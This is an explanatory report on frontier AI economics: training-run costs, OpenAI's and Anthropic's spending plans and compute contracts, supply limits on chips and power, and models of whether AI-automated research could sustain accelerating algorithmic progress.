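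Growth in compute and growth in performance per dollar together give another estimate of how fast the cost of frontier runs is rising. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4-fold annual growth in cost, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports.

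For a fixed capability, both changes reduce the cost. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer needs a third as much compute as a year earlier and gets 1.49 times as much for each dollar. The cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5. Starting from a run that costs $1 billion:

| Year | New frontier model | Matching the frontier model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
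| 1 | $3.4 billion | $224 million |
| 2 | $11.3 billion | $50 million |
| 3 | $37.8 billion | $11 million |

A company that follows one year behind the leader pays a fifteenth of what the leader pays, because effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3) and both companies face the same chip prices. In year 3, for instance, the follower could match the best model of year 2 for about $2.5 billion. But to stay one year behind, it has to spend 3.4 times as much each year. If catch-up progress is 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the follower pays a fiftieth of what the leader pays.

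Chip performance per dollar improves less steadily than this calculation suggests. Epoch AI reports that it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips became the majority of new spending. The figure also applies to buying chips, but the leading independent developers mostly rent theirs. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year because supply was tight. If the price of computation stays flat for a year, the next frontier run costs 5 times as much as the last instead of 3.4 times.

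For a developer that buys its own cluster, the purchase price rises more slowly than the amortised cost, because part of the growth in compute comes from longer runs, which need no extra chips. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, the purchase price grows by a factor of 5/(1.49 × 1.4), or 2.4 a year. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5-fold annual growth up to 2023. However, run length can't keep growing for long. Once it stops, the purchase price will rise as fast as the amortised cost, 3.4-fold a year, if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

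### From the final run to the full cost of a model

Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and some attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. They estimated the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's entire development at $90 million.

They also estimated staff costs for GPT-4 and three other models. Pay and equity for researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost, and hardware made up 47 to 64 percent. If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, the model cost $140 million to $190 million to develop, around four times the cost of its final run. The staff figures are rough because, for most of the models, the team worked from the list of contributors and guessed that a typical one had spent about a fifth of their working time on the project.

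The final run is probably a smaller share of the total now. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and training compute as it did on final runs. That ratio isn't strictly comparable with Cottier and colleagues' 1.2 to 4, because they counted only the work that led to one model, while a company's research budget also includes work on later models and on models it never releases. The whole research budget is the relevant figure for predicting what a company has to pay.

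Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data, and company accounts don't provide it. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs reports from the company's leaked accounts that research and development cost $7.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 figure, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, and the remaining $8.6 billion has to cover salaries, data and any compute from other suppliers, in unknown proportions.

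OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), of which about $16 billion went on cloud compute, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. Even a perfect forecast of the compute bill would therefore have missed more than half of the company's costs.

### A three-year forecast

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute in year 0, has 100 million users and releases one major model a year. Its development spending, which covers experiments and training, grows 3.4-fold a year, in line with the frontier trend. The final training run accounts for a tenth of development spending, as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

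The number of users doubles every year. The compute cost of serving each user stays the same, because people switch to better and dearer models as the older ones get cheaper. The table compares three ways of dividing the initial $10 billion between development and serving users:

| | Training dominates (80:20) | Even split (50:50) | Inference dominates (20:80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 0** | | | |
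| Development | $8 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| of which final run | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Serving users | $2 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total per user | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| **Year 3** | | | |
| Development (compute cost of that year's model) | $302 billion | $189 billion | $76 billion |
| of which final run | $30 billion | $19 billion | $7.6 billion |
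| Serving users | $16 billion | $40 billion | $64 billion |
| Total | $318 billion | $229 billion | $140 billion |
| Total per user | $398 | $286 | $175 |

Total spending grows 32-fold if training dominates at the start and 14-fold if inference does, because spending on development grows faster than spending on inference. Even when inference dominates at the start, development rises from a fifth of compute spending to more than half by year 3.

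Serving one user still costs $20, $50 or $80 a year, as in year 0. But the developer has to recover 1.7 to 4 times as much from each user as it did then, because the cost of a new model grows faster than the number of users.

These results depend on development spending growing faster than spending on users. If spending on users also grew 3.4-fold a year, every total would be $378 billion, whatever the initial split. If it grew 5-fold, the order would reverse, with totals of $552 billion, $814 billion and $1.08 trillion.

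The two leading companies have recently shifted their spending in different directions, Anthropic toward research and training and OpenAI, apparently, slightly toward serving customers. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute for research, training and internal use grew about 5-fold by Tom's Hardware's estimate, while its cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. At OpenAI, according to Jacobs, research and development costs grew 2.5-fold in 2025, and the cost of revenue, probably mostly inference, grew 2.8-fold. With more chips, Anthropic might also have shifted toward serving customers, since they wanted more compute than it could supply.

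Counting only the final training run badly understates what a developer spends. In the example's three cases, the run is 8, 5 and 2 percent of the compute bill in year 0. Assuming that the whole bill grows as fast as the final run can overstate future spending. That assumption gives a year 3 forecast of $378 billion in all three cases, which is 2.7 times too high for the developer that initially spent mostly on inference.

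The cost of final runs can also fall while total spending rises, as very likely happened at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A company that builds several models on one pre-training run, as analysts believe OpenAI did with GPT-4o, spends little on each new final run but may spend heavily on the experiments behind it.

### What the companies plan to spend

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) three weeks later. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, although figures for part of a year may be unaudited. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and Hindustan Times reports that it has postponed its listing until next year. Its audited figures are known only from the leak.

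Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and its growth at 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $7.3 billion in 2025 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's October filing doesn't give the cost of individual training runs, so even audited accounts don't show what a frontier model costs to train.

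The next table compares reported figures and plans with what each company would spend if its 2025 spending grew 3.4-fold a year, the growth rate for frontier runs. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | OpenAI, on trend | OpenAI, reported or implied | Anthropic, on trend | Anthropic, reported or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 16 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 2026 | 54 | 50 | 24 | About 29 |
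| 2027 | 180 | About 110 | 82 | |
| 2028 | 605 | | 276 | About 103, from its largest contracts |
| 2030 | 6,800 | | 3,100 | |

The companies' spending plans for 2026 are close to the trend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion. Anthropic will reach about $29 billion if it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

The figure for OpenAI's spending in 2027 is a rough calculation from its electricity capacity. The company's data centres drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, an average of about 1.25 over the year. Its $16 billion of spending in 2025 therefore works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put its capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. At the same price per gigawatt, that implies spending of $47 billion in 2026, close to Brockman's $50 billion. OpenAI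 expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 at the end of the year, it would spend about $110 billion in 2027. Its spending would grow about 2.2-fold that year, after tripling in 2026.

Anthropic's plans have to be pieced together from its contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that the October filing divides the company's commitments into those due before the end of 2030 and those due later, but with the amounts removed. Published totals therefore differ:

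| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters | Spending over ten years, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune | Future compute and infrastructure commitments |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All contracts named in the filing, including some maximums and estimates |

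The third total, from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), consists of $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The highest total includes up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips rented from SpaceX, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Most of the other large contracts are much harder to leave. According to Reuters, about 80 percent of the $518 billion in the earlier prospectus either could not be canceled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the chips.

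These sums are less extreme than they look because they are spread over years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. If they delivered it in 2028, Anthropic's spending would have grown about 1.9-fold a year from 2026. That rate is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because the company can sign more contracts.

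Whether Anthropic can pay depends on its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 in early 2025. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, but compute spending grew faster, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $67 billion, about two-thirds of the $103 billion. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to commit the money before it knows how much it will earn.

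### Why the trend can't reach 2030 unchanged

If the 3.4-fold trend continued, OpenAI and Anthropic would together spend almost $10 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending on these by about 70 percent a year. If the whole industry's spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $8.4 trillion in 2030, which is less than the two companies alone would spend on the 3.4-fold trend.

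So far, the leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The two companies would run out of additional share to take sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded as quickly.

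After that, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, consistent with annual increases of 70 percent in spending and 49 percent in performance per dollar. For the developers' compute to keep growing 4-fold a year, the whole industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

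A forecast for 2030 should therefore allow for slower growth. If OpenAI spends $110 billion in 2027 and its spending then grows at the industry's recent rate of 1.7-fold a year, it will spend about $540 billion in 2030. That is less than a tenth of the $6.8 trillion that the trend for frontier training runs would imply.

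## What happens to algorithmic progress if compute growth slows?

If compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress will probably slow too. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. AI systems that do research might offset this slowdown. Two estimates from autumn 2026 put their effect near or somewhat below the level at which progress could speed up without more chips, but both estimates are very uncertain.

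### Limits on the supply of compute

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only while they keep taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the AI chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these H100 equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent, and the five best-equipped developers, which include the AI labs at Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

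The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, half the rate for the largest training runs. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grew 5-fold, that run's share of world compute would double every year, and a share of 1 percent today would reach 64 percent in six years. Training for longer can close the gap only temporarily, because runs of more than about nine months waste effort.

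Power and construction also limit supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings that house them. OpenAI alone expects to have about that much capacity in 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

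Money may be the first limit on compute growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres is nearly $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1 percent of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies.

The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing, though. If new capacity had been rising 2.5-fold a year before then, and performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and annual growth would settle towards 1.5-fold.

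### What past inventions needed

Compute improves algorithmic efficiency partly by letting researchers run experiments, which took far more of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024 than final training runs did. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such research needs. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them.

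| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |
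| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

One H100 at 40 percent utilisation could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Many of these nine, such as ZeRO, let developers do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers needed many chips to test them, but only briefly.

Barnett found that researchers could still have made about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied if each project had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

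However, his figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and often the later tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. He also counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped. The Transformer would have fit easily within either limit, but its advantage over older designs seems to grow with compute, and developers got most of the benefit in training runs thousands of times larger than those in the original paper. With little compute, researchers might still have invented the Transformer but gained much less from it.

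The compute used in algorithmic research is also growing. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount used rose 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Some of this rise may reflect researchers using larger machines as they became available. If the trend continued, the median for such innovations would be about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. A large company could run many experiments of that size, so slower compute growth would reduce the number of ideas it could test long before any single test became impossible.

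### A forecast with slower compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what this could do to AI capabilities. They measured capability by METR's task length at 50 percent success, known as the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. With all growth rates on a logarithmic scale, the result is:

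horizon growth = e × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute grows by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which efficiency eventually improves when experimental compute grows by 1 percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

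Slower compute growth therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate and that rate halves, horizon growth halves too. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about 4-fold a year. If that rate corresponds to a horizon doubling time of seven months, 2.5-fold annual growth would lengthen the doubling time to about 11 months, and 1.5-fold growth to about two years.

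The team applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

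A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If the rate of progress halves, a milestone that was one year away at the old rate takes two years to reach, and one that was four years away takes eight.

To test part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as their model requires. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, so they added the pessimistic version in the last row. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

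This test also can't show that slower compute growth would slow the search for better methods, because compute and horizons both grew steadily throughout the period. That claim depends on the model's form. The steady relationship has since become doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the doubling time of horizons at four to seven months, and growth in training compute hasn't visibly sped up to match the faster end of that range. Companies may have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and experiments without outsiders noticing, or something other than compute may have become more productive.

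Adding human researchers to the model changes its forecast little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI labour could change the forecast far more, but the model excludes that possibility by assuming that compute for experiments is always the bottleneck.

### Progress on a fixed number of chips

The opposing view is that AI systems could keep improving AI even if nobody added chips. Suppose AI systems can do all the research. If better methods halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. These researchers find further improvements, which let the chips run still more researchers. But improvements get harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

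The return to research effort, r, measures this. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, where effort now includes all the work that goes into research instead of experimental compute alone. If r is above one, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below one, progress continues but keeps slowing.

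Suppose that twice as many AI researchers always work twice as fast, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.8 |

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data, but all the uncertainty about how fast efficiency has improved carries over to the estimate.

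*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It adds a second condition, that AI systems become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, because many weak AI researchers can't replace a strong one. This condition looks easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied all the inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

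The model behind this 49 percent covers only the compute used to run AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, so the figure isn't a forecast for a world short of chips.

### How strong is the loop today?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, concludes that AI isn't yet speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. The paper multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration can be sustained only if their product exceeds one.

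The first number is the return to research effort, which the paper sets at 1 because efficiency, research staff and computing power have each grown roughly 3-fold a year. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third, which the paper estimates at 6.5, is the gain in ECI points when effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7).

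With these values, one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. The paper compares this with the gain across the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, or 0.087 on a logarithmic scale. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

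The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But the result is equally sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress. The table repeats the calculation with faster rates, with research effort still tripling each year:

| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research effort | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
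| 7-fold | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The same 9 percent would be enough at Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year. Research effort may also be growing much faster than 3-fold, which would lower the return again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

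The figure of 6.5 is another weak point because it probably includes some gains that came from newer methods rather than from compute. A lower figure would raise the 15 percent.

The paper predicts that the loop will strengthen as models become more useful in research, so it doesn't rule out an acceleration soon. There are also signs of limits. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains for longer.

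Progress on a fixed stock of chips would also be harder because some algorithmic improvements depend on scale, so past efficiency gains overstate what AI researchers could achieve with training runs of constant size. The paper suggests one way around this: researchers who expected no more compute would look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

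### Would data run out?

Much of the measured efficiency gain may come from better data, so AI researchers would need a continuing supply of it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data would slow the acceleration without preventing it. The amount of data is the smaller concern, because researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

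Improving the quality of training data is harder. Once AI systems surpass the human experts who now write examples for them, they will have to make better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers they can check. They will also lack good material about their own inventions. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human explanations and programs, but no comparable material will exist for whatever replaces it.

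Forethought expects these obstacles to lengthen every step by a similar proportion. If each step takes 50 percent longer, successive steps that were getting shorter will still get shorter. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

That reasoning holds only if the shortage leaves r unchanged, which it might not. Estimates of r are based on past efficiency gains, including those from human data. If a third of the gains came from a source that ran out, and nothing replaced it, an r of 1.07 would fall to about 0.7 and each step would take longer than the last. Some evidence supports Forethought's view, since developers already work close to the limit of expert quality in many areas and progress in those areas may not have slowed.

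Forethought takes the compute problem more seriously. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, and Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

Even a high r might not be enough. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers who don't coordinate repeat one another's work. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a sequence of experiments in which each depends on the last.

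Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at any moment. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates later and less sharply. If it grows only exponentially, automation may speed up progress without continuing to accelerate it.

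AI systems doing research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. He identifies a quantity that earlier models left out but has no estimate of its size.

### Measurements that would separate the views

The most useful measurement is the rate of efficiency progress in frontier models since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, more than all the other inputs combined. Companies could provide this measurement by publishing the training compute of new models. Measuring efficiency gains separately for small and large training runs would also show how much of the progress would continue if runs stopped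 growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that a company test whether experiments or researchers are the bottleneck by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Because this would be expensive, the paper also suggests two cheaper alternatives. The company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling compute helped a great deal and doubling researchers hardly helped at all, that would support the assumption behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast.

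Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and the same amount of time to solve it. Keeping the time fixed separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements over a long project. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

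A real slowdown would be the most direct test of whether algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. If one company's compute growth fell and its rivals' didn't, that company's efficiency gains would slow within months under Whitfill and colleagues' model. Outsiders could check this only if the company disclosed how much compute it used for both research and training.
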